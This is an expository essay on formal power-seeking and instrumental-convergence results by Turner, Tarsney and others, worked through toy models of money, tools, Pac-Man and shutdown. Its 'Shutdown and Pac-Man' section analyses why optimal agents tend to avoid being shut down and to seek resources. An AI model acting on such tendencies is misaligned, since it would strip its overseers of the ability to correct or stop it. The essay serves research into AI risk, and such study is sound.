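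Waiting is optimal with probability 7/12 under the uniform distribution with the same γ, but in only 5/12 of cases in the orbit of these costs. Waiting exposes the agent to a cost that the direct route avoids, and one extra chance of a very large cost can outweigh the benefit of choosing later. The detour through the shop removes this disadvantage. With a sixth cost of 10 billion for the extra state, waiting is better in 432 of 720 reshufflings, or 60%.

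Turner and colleagues apply the result informally to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase at once would strictly reduce the robot's options, which suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies are hard to find in most environments.

### Long-run outcomes

Their other main result drops the requirement that intermediate steps match, because it concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent's average reward depends only on what fraction of its time it eventually spends in each state. Turner and colleagues call these fractions a recurrent state distribution, which we can think of as a long-run outcome. The candy environment has three: candy forever, chocolate forever and hugs forever. A swimmer who must surface after every dive can spend all her time at the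 surface, or half of it there and half below, but not all of it below.

Let A and B be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from s. If A contains a relabelled copy of B, then

P_D(A, average) ≥_most P_D(B, average),

where P_D(A, average) is the probability that at least one outcome in A gives the highest possible average reward. There is again a condition to stop the swap from disturbing anything else. No other outcome that could be uniquely best may involve the same states as A or B. If A also contains an outcome outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse relation fails.

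This covers the original choice between candy and wait. Let A contain chocolate forever and hugs forever, and let B contain candy forever. Swapping candy with chocolate turns B into part of A, with hugs left over. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend to end up with chocolate or hugs, and they tend to wait because waiting is the only way to get either. In the orbit of the five costs, waiting is better for these agents in 80 of the 120 cases, compared with 50 when γ was one half.

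Turner and colleagues expect this result to apply to many environments because the world is often regular. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes divide into three similar sets, one for each room. If one door leads permanently to one such room and another leads permanently to two, the outcomes beyond the second door include a copy of those beyond the first.

The match can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the agent at wait gets what it chose nine times out of ten and otherwise gets the other option, permanently. Its long-run prospects at wait are then two mixtures of chocolate and hug, and no relabelling turns the certainty of candy into a mixture. Under the uniform distribution, waiting would still be optimal with probability 0.63. With the five costs, however, a one-in-ten chance of a cost at least a hundred times higher is enough to deter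 the agent. Waiting is now better only when candy has the highest cost of the three final states, which happens in 40 of the 120 cases, so a small amount of uncertainty has reversed the majority. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance makes their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of outcomes that are "almost similar" to future work.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

A special case of the average-reward result concerns states where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least two such states, then for most distributions, ending up somewhere other than a given one of them is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in it. If the agent can reach three or more, it is not also true that for most distributions staying is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up elsewhere.

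This is true of any such state, however harmless. A robot that can stop anywhere in a room tends not to stay forever at the exact centre of the floor, because there are many other places to stay. It may pass through the centre on its way to one of them.

A robot can enter the centre of the room and leave again, but it cannot leave shutdown if shutdown is a terminal state. An agent that tends to end up elsewhere must therefore avoid entering shutdown at all. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments, agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid being shut down. This follows from shutdown being only one of several long-run outcomes, and does not require the agent to fear death or be rewarded for survival.

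The conclusion is about average reward. Thorstad's summary of the theory derives it at every discount rate from the result about relabelled copies. But in his example, the agent can shut down in one step, while each alternative is a room with an entrance where the agent cannot remain. The relabelling fails here for the same reason it fails for candy.

Turner and colleagues also apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze while avoiding ghosts. They keep the rules of movement but replace the usual score with an arbitrary reward function. In their example, a ghost is just to the left of the player. Going left ends the game in a terminal state that shows the final position on the screen, while going another way leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. So going left tends not to be optimal, even though most of the reward functions look nothing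 like the game's real score.

The argument shows only that the player tends to avoid dying there and then. Each final screen is a separate terminal state, so the thousands of outcomes still reachable may include many other ways to lose. A reward function that ranks one of those losses highest also gives the player a reason to avoid the ghost on the left.

If an action keeps thousands of alternatives open, we would expect it to be optimal for much more than a bare majority of reward functions. When an agent can reach k states where it could stay forever, all with different rewards, a particular one has the highest reward in only 1/k of the ways to reshuffle those rewards. But "for most" guarantees only that at least half of the reshufflings favor the action. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million different swaps that all support the same conclusion would guarantee a stronger tendency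 than a single swap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that they would under certain conditions.

A version of Pac-Man with three outcomes shows how an action can be optimal for most reward functions. Pac-Man is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple, and the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and death by ghost has the highest reward in two of them. Swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's or the apple's turns each of these two into two assignments where a fruit has the highest reward. These four assignments are all different, so avoiding the ghost is optimal in four of the six.

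| Assignment that makes death optimal | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost 10, cherry 5, apple 0 | Ghost 5, cherry 10, apple 0 | Ghost 0, cherry 5, apple 10 |
| Ghost 10, cherry 0, apple 5 | Ghost 0, cherry 10, apple 5 | Ghost 5, cherry 0, apple 10 |

A fruit is best in all four of the new assignments, and no assignment appears twice, so survival is optimal twice as often as death. The same reasoning applies in general if each of n different swaps turns any reward function that favours one set of outcomes into one that favours another set, and no resulting function appears twice. Every orbit then contains at least n times as many reward functions that favour the second set as favour the first.

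The theorem is about the sizes of the sets, and the larger set need not have anything to do with power. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, for a player who takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They treat the game as having five actions: left, right, up, down and jump. At least four times as many reshufflings favour one of the other actions as favour going down. The same would be true of jumping. The theorem supports a conclusion about power only if the agent must also keep its options open to reach the larger set, as Pac-Man must stay alive to reach the fruit.

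### Routes, resources and real systems

The average-reward result concerns where agents end up, and by itself it implies nothing about how they get there. We can infer which action an agent will tend to take only when each action leads to a separate set of long-run outcomes. Shutdown and the ghost in Pac-Man both create choices like this. If the paths rejoin, an agent may reach the larger set by either route, and an action that seeks more POWER can be an unnecessary detour for most goals.

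It also does not follow that agents with a discount rate of, say, 0.99 behave the same way. For any one reward function, the optimal policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the rewards. Suppose the reward is −100 million for wait, −100 for candy and −1 for chocolate. An agent that maximises average reward will wait, because it receives the −100 million only once. A discounting agent will wait only if γ is above about 0.999999. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between the two kinds of agent to future work.

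Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would usually gather resources as a way of gaining power, and that other agents would be worse off for it. As Thorstad notes, they offer no extended argument for this. The theorems compare sets of options for a single agent. They don't identify which states involve more money or computing hardware, or show that one agent's gain is another's loss. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

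The theorems apply even less directly to actual AI systems, because they assume a finite environment, an agent that can see its complete state, and an exactly optimal policy. In most real tasks the agent can see only part of the situation, and training rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also note that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. They worry that designers may find it hard to identify the reward functions that give an agent no reason to seek power in harmful ways.

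## Where having more power and being useful for most goals come apart

POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for one goal can outweigh small gains for many. The size of a gain doesn't affect optimality probability, which is a share of goals.

Suppose an agent has one of ten equally likely goals and can have one of two resources. Resource A adds 0.1 to the reward the agent can get under each of the first nine goals. Resource B adds 1 under the tenth goal and nothing under the others.

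| Resource | Gain under each of goals 1 to 9 | Gain under goal 10 | Average gain | Goals that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

An agent that must choose before it learns its goal should take B, which has the higher average. But if ten agents each have a different one of these goals and know their own, nine will take A. So B gives an agent more power on average, even though A is convergently instrumental.

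The average compares the sizes of rewards across goals. If we multiply all the tenth goal's rewards by 0.8, B's average gain falls to 0.08 and A does better on both measures. Multiplying all of a goal's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so an agent with the tenth goal would behave exactly as before, and we can't tell from its behaviour which scale is right. Turner and colleagues get a common scale from the distribution D, for example by drawing every reward from the range 0 to 1. Someone who doubts that a reward of 1 means the same for a violinist as for a swimmer has a reason to distrust the average but not the share.

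### An exit that no agent needs

The two measures can give different results even when every reward comes from the same range. An example appears in an appendix to a later version of the paper Turner first published in 2019 as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*.

We can reproduce it by adding an exit to the candy environment, so that an agent that has taken the candy can then go to wait. When γ is close to 1, the figures under the uniform distribution are roughly as follows.

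| | Candy | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| POWER without the exit | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| POWER with the exit | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Share of reward functions for which going there from the start is optimal, with or without the exit | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With the exit, an agent at candy can end up with candy, chocolate or hugs, so its POWER is the average of the highest of the three rewards. At wait, it can no longer get the candy. Taking the candy therefore seeks more POWER than waiting, but it is still optimal for only a third of reward functions.

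The share stays the same because no agent at the start needs the exit from candy. Suppose an agent goes straight to wait and then to the better of chocolate and a hug, and let X be its average reward per step, with later steps discounted. An agent that stops at candy for one step on the way gets (1 − γ)R(candy) + γX. This lies between R(candy) and X, so either staying at candy or skipping it is at least as good. Turner calls the exit "useless" for an agent at the start.

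The agent can reach chocolate and hugs from either state, so they count toward the POWER of both. They count toward optimality probability only for *wait*, which is the quicker route to them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a story with a similar structure. A school leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. After trade school, she can still go to college. If only careers bring reward, and each is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal two thirds of the time. But trade school keeps all three careers open. If career rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the POWER of trade school approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, while that of college stays at 2/3. If each stage of training also takes one step, trade school has more POWER whenever γ is above about 0.82.

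The disagreement depends on delayed rewards being worth less. If the school leaver cared only about her average reward over an unlimited future, the extra time at trade school would not lower that average. Trade school would then be an optimal first step for every reward function, while college would be optimal for two thirds of them.

Turner explains the difference by imagining an agent "airdropped" into an environment with a randomly chosen goal. If the agent had to pick a landing place before learning the goal, it should pick the state with the most POWER. Similarly, a school leaver who had to enrol somewhere before finding out which career suited her would have a good reason to choose trade school. An agent that already knows its goal and has a fixed starting point can often take a more direct path.

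### A one-way street

In an online discussion with Turner, a critic of the theorems described a one-way street where the two measures disagree at nearly every step. A car can stay where it is or drive to the next place, but can never go back. Suppose there are five places and the last represents shutdown. For γ close to 1, the figures under the uniform distribution are roughly as follows.

| Place | POWER if the car stays | POWER if it moves on | Share of reward functions for which moving on is optimal |
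|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5/6 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Second | 4/5 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Third | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fourth | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Staying at the first place keeps all five places within reach, and moving on gives up one of them. But staying there forever is optimal only if the first place has the highest reward, which happens in one case out of five. In the other four, the driver must give up some POWER to reach a better place.

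Turner proves that every environment has a policy that takes a maximally power-seeking action in every state. On this street, with γ close to 1, that policy leaves the car at the first place forever and earns an average reward of 1/2, while an optimal driver earns about 5/6.

Turner accepted the example but replied that agents which maximise average reward still tend to end up somewhere other than the last place, as his theorem about long-run outcomes predicts. They do so for four fifths of reward functions, so most agents on this street avoid shutdown, even though most also begin with a move that reduces their POWER.

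The critic raised a similar objection to the robot and vase example. If the only long-run outcomes are an intact vase and a broken one, the robot is in the same position as the car at the fourth place. Breaking the vase lowers the robot's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, but it is optimal for half of all reward functions. Swapping the rewards for the two outcomes turns every reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so neither kind can outnumber the other.

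Turner answered that he had meant something narrower. He argued that if the robot can move forward with or without breaking the vase, and similar paths lie ahead either way, most reward functions favour leaving the vase intact for the moment, since the robot can still break it later. The critic did not accept this either. Breaking the vase always removes an option, but how many goals call for breaking it depends on which other outcomes the model includes and how the robot reaches them.

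### Short horizons and skewed rewards

The measures can also disagree when two routes never meet, unlike in the candy, school and street examples, where some outcomes remain reachable whichever action the agent takes. Turner describes a traveller at a crossroads who can go to a glade and stay there, or go to an oasis, then a rock, and settle either in the mountains or in a house. The oasis has more POWER because the traveller still has a choice to make after reaching it.

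Suppose each state's reward is independent and falls below x with probability x², for x between 0 and 1. High rewards are more common than low ones. The average reward is 2/3, but the median is about 0.71, because a few very low rewards pull the average down.

Let γ be 0.12, so the traveller cares mostly about the next step. Her reward per step on the oasis route is

Y = 0.88R(oasis) + 0.1056R(rock) + 0.0144M,

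where M is the higher of the rewards for the mountains and the house. Y is a weighted average of several rewards, so it is less likely than a single reward to be very high or very low. It tends to be closer to 2/3, while the glade's single reward is above 0.71 half the time. The glade is therefore optimal slightly more often. Its optimality probability is 1 − E[Y²], or about 0.51, even though POWER is only 0.67 there, compared with 0.68 at the oasis.

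In an informal account of this example, Turner put the glade's share at about 91%, but that is impossible for the distribution he specified. The average of Y is at least 2/3 at every discount rate, so the average of Y² is at least 4/9, and the glade can be optimal for at most 5/9 of reward functions. The counterexample still works, but by a small margin. It fails when the traveller is patient, because the glade's share falls below one half once γ is above about 0.43 and approaches 1/3 as γ approaches 1.

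With uniform rewards, the glade is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ²/6, which never exceeds 1/2. So the result depends on the shape of the reward distribution as well as the traveller's impatience.

### How Turner corrected the original claim

According to the 2019 paper's abstract, "optimal policies tend to seek power over the environment" for a neutral class of reward distributions. Later in the paper, Turner wrote that optimal, farsighted agents would usually acquire resources and avoid deactivation. He warned that agents do not always head for the states with the most POWER, but he based his broad conclusion on a theorem about a different quantity, which is how much a set of paths contributes to the POWER of the agent's current state.

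To calculate a contribution, we add up the rewards from only those reward functions for which one of those paths is optimal, weighted by probability. In the candy environment with the exit, an agent with γ close to 1 gets an average reward of 3/4 from the start. Waiting is best for two thirds of reward functions and contributes 1/2. Taking the candy is best for the other third and contributes the remaining 1/4.

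The theorem gives a lower bound on the ratio between how often two options are optimal. The bound is the ratio between their contributions divided by a factor, which is the average highest reward among all the states divided by the average reward of a single state. With five states and uniform rewards, this factor is 5/6 divided by 1/2, or 5/3. Waiting contributes twice as much as taking the candy, so the theorem guarantees that waiting is optimal at least 1.2 times as often. It is actually optimal twice as often. The bound is loose because an option that brings higher rewards when it is optimal can contribute more without being optimal more often.

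The theorem was valid, but Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted it. A path contributes only under the reward functions for which it is optimal, so calculating its contribution requires already knowing when it is optimal. A path's contribution is also not the same as the POWER of the state it leads to. With the exit, candy has more POWER than wait, but taking the candy contributes only half as much to the POWER of the start as waiting does. The theorem therefore could not show that most agents would seek a resource merely because it would give them more power.

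Turner quickly conceded that the school example ruled out a theorem that agents seek out whichever future states have the most power. But he still thought there was a good chance of proving that agents tend to move from a given state towards states that give them more control. A year later, he concluded that this was not true in general either. He used the crossroads as a counterexample, arguing that any reasonable definition of power must assign more power to a traveller with a choice ahead than to one with none.

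Turner replaced the original claim with a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power under certain conditions. The later title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, omits those conditions. The critic who proposed the one-way street complained that readers might take the paper as proof of a central argument about AI risk. Turner replied that he had already hedged the claims in the paper.

### When the two agree

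POWER and optimality probability agree most clearly when a patient agent chooses between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. Suppose one action leads to a choice of m permanent outcomes and the other to a choice of n, and all rewards are independent and uniform. As γ approaches 1, POWER after the two actions approaches m/(m + 1) and n/(n + 1), and the probability that each action is optimal approaches m/(m + n) and n/(m + n). The action that leads to more outcomes therefore scores higher on both measures.

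For agents that maximise average reward, Turner found that the two measures also tend to agree at any fork where one set of long-run outcomes includes a relabelled copy of the other. Adding the exit to the candy environment removes the fork, because the agent can then reach chocolate and hugs after either action. The one-way street has no fork either, since a car that stays can still drive on later.

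Turner gives an example from noughts and crosses in which the final boards have arbitrary rewards instead of counting as wins or losses. In one position, one move keeps the game going and leaves five final boards to choose from, while five other moves each end the game at once. For a very patient player, POWER is about 5/6 after continuing and 1/2 after any move that ends the game. Each move that ends the game is optimal for a tenth of the reward functions. Continuing is optimal for half of them, which is five times as many but still not a majority.

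Even when POWER and the share of goals for which an action is optimal rank two actions the same way, the gap between the actions can be much larger on one measure than on the other. If one road leads to ten outcomes and another to one, POWER is about 0.91 beyond the first and 0.5 beyond the second. If the roads instead lead to a hundred outcomes and ten, POWER is about 0.99 and 0.91. The first road is optimal ten times as often as the second in both cases, so a small difference in POWER can accompany a large difference in the number of goals an action serves.

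The traveller at the crossroads also chooses between two routes, but her discount factor γ is only 0.12, so she hardly cares where each one ends. Her routes also do not meet the stricter condition that Turner and colleagues require for impatient agents.

Both measures also assume that the agent knows how to reach every outcome. Turner notes that for anyone buying a lottery ticket, some policy picks the winning one, but that it seems wrong to say they have the power to win. Suppose one room has two ordinary exits and another has three, two of them with combination locks. For a fully informed, patient agent, the second room has a POWER of about 3/4 and is better for three fifths of reward functions. An agent that doesn't know the combinations can use only one exit in the second room, so the first room is better for two thirds of reward functions. Turner's version of POWER for imperfect agents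 uses the policies an agent would actually find, so it gives the uninformed agent more power in the first room (about 2/3) than in the second (about 1/2).

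## Why money helps with most goals and a specialised tool does not

Turner and colleagues introduce their definition of power by repeating the saying that money is power and adding that money is useful for many goals. A specialised tool such as a violin bow is useful for far fewer.

Suppose a woman has one free morning, which she can spend earning money or fetching a bow from a friend. The money will buy a bicycle, a greenhouse, a dinghy or a sofa, but only one of them. The bow will only let her play in a concert, and nobody will sell her a bow in time. We treat all five outcomes as permanent and draw every reward from the uniform distribution, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best.

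| First step | Outcomes it leads to | POWER after taking it | Share of goals for which it is the right first step, with γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn money | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Fetch the bow | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

The bow is instrumental because it helps with at least one goal, while money is convergently instrumental because it is the right first step for most goals. Money's advantage doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five outcomes, and a very patient agent should earn the money in 96 of them.

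The two values of 4/5 in the first row match by coincidence. POWER is 4/5 because the highest of four random rewards is 4/5 on average. The share is 4/5 because four of the five outcomes require money. If the bow also led to a recording contract, money would still have a POWER of 4/5, but it would be the right first step for only 2/3 of goals.

The share also depends on which outcomes we list. If the list had four concerts and one sofa, the bow would be convergently instrumental and money would not. So we need some reason to think that money really makes more outcomes possible than a bow does.

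### Budget sets

Economists' theory of consumer choice partly explains why money helps with most goals. A bundle is a list of how much of each good a person buys, and her budget set contains every bundle she can afford. If p is the list of prices and m is the amount she can spend, she can afford any bundle x whose total cost p·x satisfies p·x ≤ m.

If m goes up and prices stay the same, she can still afford every bundle she could afford before. Suppose theatre tickets cost £3 and meals cost £2. With £6 she can afford seven different bundles, counting the empty one. With £12 she can afford 19, including the original seven.

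Now take any goal that ranks bundles, and write v(m) for the value of the best bundle she can afford. The best member of a set can't get worse when we add members, so

v(m′) ≥ v(m) whenever m′ > m.

This holds whether she wants as many tickets as possible, exactly two meals, or nothing at all, so more money never leaves her worse off under any goal defined over bundles. But the inequality allows ties. For example, someone who wants only one ticket does just as well with £6 as with £12.

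A free bow passes the same test, since its owner can leave it unused. But extra money helps with more goals, because it is useful to anyone who wants more of something on sale, while a bow helps only people who want to do something with one.

Suppose she has to choose between the bow and £100 in cash, when a shop sells the bow for £100 and getting there takes no time or money. The cash is at least as good as the bow for every goal defined over bundles, because she could buy the bow with it. The bow is as good as the cash for all these goals only if she can resell it for £100. In a market where everybody buys and sells bows at the same price, owning a bow is equivalent to holding that amount of money. A specialised tool is a poor substitute for money when its owner can't easily exchange it for something else.

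### Conditions on the argument

Extra money is useless but harmless if there is no market, if what she wants isn't for sale, or if she already has everything she wants. It can leave her worse off if she has to give something up to get it, if she objects to having it, or if other people react to her having it.

Turner's example of a missing market is a person living alone near Alpha Centauri. Banknotes would be little use there because nobody would accept them. However many the person had, their budget set would contain only the empty bundle. If they had also packed a violin, a bow would be more useful than banknotes.

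Whether something is a resource therefore depends on where the agent is and what else it has. Turner makes a similar point about travel. Someone who wants to reach a random place on Earth as quickly as possible should usually start by driving to the nearest airport. But if they have a private jet at home that can fly anywhere, driving to the airport wastes time for most destinations.

Even in a rich city, some goals involve things nobody can sell. A mathematician may want to find a proof herself, and a runner may want to win a race fairly. Money might help indirectly by paying for free time or a coach, but they can't buy the result, because how they get it is part of what they want. A goal like this is not defined over bundles, so the inequality doesn't apply to it.

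The budget-set argument compares having more money with having less, but ignores what the agent gives up to get it. Suppose money takes k steps longer to get than the bow, and only the final outcome brings any reward. The woman then compares the value of the concert with the value of the best of the four things money can buy, multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. Earning money is the right choice for 4/5 × γ^k of goals. If γ is 0.9, the share is about 52% with four extra steps and 47% with five. An agent may also have moral reasons not to get money in a particular way. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals but would not rob a bank to get it.

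A friar who has taken a vow of poverty may object to having money at all. Giving it away wouldn't help, because he would already have broken the vow by accepting it. His goal covers what he does and owns along the way as well as what he has at the end.

Other people's reactions can undo the advantage of having more money. If everyone's money doubles from £6 to £12 and sellers double their prices too, each person can afford the same seven bundles as before. A student who loses a bursary because her savings have passed a limit may end up with a smaller budget set than before. The argument for more money depends on prices and other income staying fixed, which is more reasonable to assume for a small purchase than for a very large fortune.

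Money also differs from the goods in a bundle in that its usefulness comes from spending it. If the woman never spent hers, she would keep all her options open, like the driver who stays at the start of the one-way street, but she would never get the bicycle or anything else she wanted the money for.

Turner imagines a clown who steals millions of dollars and then burns the money. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the clown gained power overall. In his view, the clown sought power by stealing the money and then gave it up by burning it.

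### Ranking situations by lotteries

The budget-set argument assumes that people know exactly what they will get. Tarsney generalises it to agents facing uncertainty. In his model, an agent makes a finite series of choices, chance events may occur between them, and the series ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. He compares situations by the sets of lotteries they make available, much as an economist compares budget sets.

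The agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney then imagines an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals. He represents this ignorance by drawing the utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
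- Every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's.
- The agent has no chance of being indifferent between all the outcomes.

He calls an agent with such a utility function a random agent, and assumes that it chooses at random when options tie. A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if a random agent, given a choice between two situations, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

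Tarsney's simplest ranking is inclusion, under which one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. He proves that this ranking is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent. An agent never loses by having more lotteries to choose from, and under some utility functions an added one will be best. A random agent might have such a utility function, so it is more likely than not to choose the larger set. But its chance of doing so might be only slightly above one half, since many agents may have no use for the added lotteries.

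His second ranking, interiority, is more demanding. A lottery is in the interior of a set if the set also contains every lottery close enough to it. Situation A gives an agent more power than situation B if every lottery available in B is in the interior of the set available in A. Tarsney proves that interiority is absolutely convergent. The agent can always take the best lottery available in B and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and the resulting lottery will be available in A.

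Suppose a woman's day will end with a concert, a swim or a walk. She can raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. If she also has a bow for her instrument, she can raise the chance of the concert to 2/3, leaving 1/6 for each of the others, while her other options stay the same. If she has money instead, she can raise the chance of whichever she likes to 2/3. Either resource gives her a set of achievable probabilities that includes the original set, but only money gives her one that contains the original set in its interior.

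The bow gives her more power by inclusion because it adds lotteries, but only in one direction. If she likes the concert least, she gains nothing from the bow. The money gives her more power by interiority, since it expands her options in every direction. If her utilities for the three outcomes are a, b and c, with a the highest, the money raises her expected utility by (2a − b − c)/12, which is above zero unless she likes all three equally.

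The distinction also affects how much risk she will take. Suppose she gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two 0. To get the money, she would accept any risk below 1/4 of ending up with one of the outcomes she doesn't want. If she gave two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0, she would accept a risk of up to 1/10 of ending up with the third. Tarsney shows that every random agent will accept some risk, perhaps a tiny one, to gain power by interiority. An agent may accept no risk to gain power by inclusion.

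### How well real resources fit

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can give an agent more power by interiority, but he admits that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". The resource has to help with every possible outcome, including those that can't be bought. Getting it also must not take away other options, as earning money does when it uses time the agent could have spent swimming.

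A further problem is that even a versatile resource gives nothing to an agent that can already guarantee its favourite outcome. If the woman can be certain of going for a walk without any money, money cannot make the walk more likely. The lottery that makes the walk certain is on the boundary of what is possible, so it cannot lie in the interior of any set.

Survival and information fit inclusion more easily. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent may be able to produce the same lottery by doing nothing. An agent that gets free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. These arguments are idealised too, since staying alive may require effort and few sources of information are free. Tarsney acknowledges that most, if not all, real choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open, so inclusion and interiority rarely rank an agent's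 actual options.

Neither ranking applies to the original choice between money and a bow. Only the bow leads to the concert, and only the money leads to the other four outcomes, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney's third ranking, permuted inclusion, compares them after relabelling the outcomes. If we swap the concert with the sofa, money offers everything the bow does, so money gives more power.

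Tarsney proves that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent but not strictly convergent. His counterexample has three outcomes, which we can again call a concert, a swim and a walk:

| Option | Concert | Swim | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second path, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second path, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The second path offers two lotteries, one of which is a relabelled copy of the only lottery on the first path, so the second path gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the walk has the same probability in every lottery, and the first path has the best chance of a concert. An agent takes the first path if it prefers the concert to the swim, and the second if it prefers the swim. Since both preferences are equally likely, the extra lottery does not change how likely the agent is to choose the second path.

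The extra outcomes do matter, though, in the choice between money and a bow. A random agent chooses money with probability 4/5 if no outcomes tie for best. Ties can lower this probability, but never below 3/5. Permuted inclusion guarantees only a probability of at least 1/2, so a general ranking can understate how strongly agents favour one option in a particular case.

Tarsney restores strict convergence with a fourth ranking, permuted interiority, which requires the larger set to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one in its interior. This ranking is still not absolutely convergent, because an agent may care about exactly the outcomes that the relabelling replaced. For example, it might prefer a small set of lotteries favouring the concert to a large set favouring swimming.

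### Options that power cannot rank

All four of these rankings leave some pairs of situations uncompared. Tarsney proves that no ranking can compare every pair and still predict what random agents tend to choose. More precisely, a ranking that compares every pair cannot be weakly convergent while its strict comparisons are strictly convergent.

In his proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of control over five outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/4 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving a 1/7 chance of each of the others.

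| Agent's utilities | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 6/7 |
| One outcome worth 1, four worth 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |

Easy-to-please agents want to avoid the one bad outcome, while hard-to-please agents want a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney's three conditions allow distributions in which almost every agent is easy to please and others in which almost all are hard to please. An observer who doesn't know which distribution is right can't tell which option the agent will probably choose.

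Giving each situation a numerical score doesn't help. One score Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. By this measure, favouring one outcome scores about 0.63 and ruling one out scores about 0.62. The scores give a complete ranking, but almost every agent that is easy to please would choose ruling one out, despite its lower score.

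POWER also ranks the two options once we specify a distribution over rewards. Under the uniform distribution, POWER is about 0.60 for favouring one outcome and 0.58 for ruling one out. But if most outcomes are almost equally good and one is terrible, the option of ruling one out has more POWER. The distribution contains information about the agent's goals that Tarsney's observer doesn't have.

The same problem affects resources. Insurance protects against a few bad outcomes, while equipment for one ambitious project improves the chance of a single good one. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals may have no grounds for predicting which it will buy. Money avoids the problem if it can buy either, but not if the agent has to choose between money and something money can't buy.

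### Near-absolute power

The rankings are more informative when one option gives the agent almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no other situation could be better for it. Inclusion and permuted inclusion both rank absolute power above every other situation.

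Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive, because the value of a situation changes continuously as the available lotteries change. In the example of the concert, swim and walk, a woman who cares about only one of them starts with a 1/2 chance of getting it. To gain absolute power, she would accept any risk below 1/2 of ending up with something she doesn't want. If she had started with a 99% chance, she would accept only a risk below 1%.

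Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence would be more informative about an AI system with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a world with many competing agents. In a world like ours, even the most powerful individuals have limited control, and pursuing power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life. So whether the result helps predict an AI system's behaviour depends on the system's opportunities and how satisfactory its prospects already are.

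It also depends on whether the agent objects to seeking power. In his main results, Tarsney assumes that agents care only about final outcomes. He accepts that if they might also be strongly averse to some kinds of action, as the friar is to accepting money, no ranking could be absolutely convergent. He thinks, but doesn't prove, that weak and strict convergence could still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think an aversion to power is more likely than an attraction to it.

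### A model with resources built in

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) include resources in their model from the start, whereas Tarsney and Turner start with what an agent can achieve and then ask whether resources expand it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there, and those actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

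They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses at each step and produces something new at least once. If the plan needs no resources to begin with, it is a "free lunch". Solar panels illustrate the idea, since they later collect more energy than it takes to make them.

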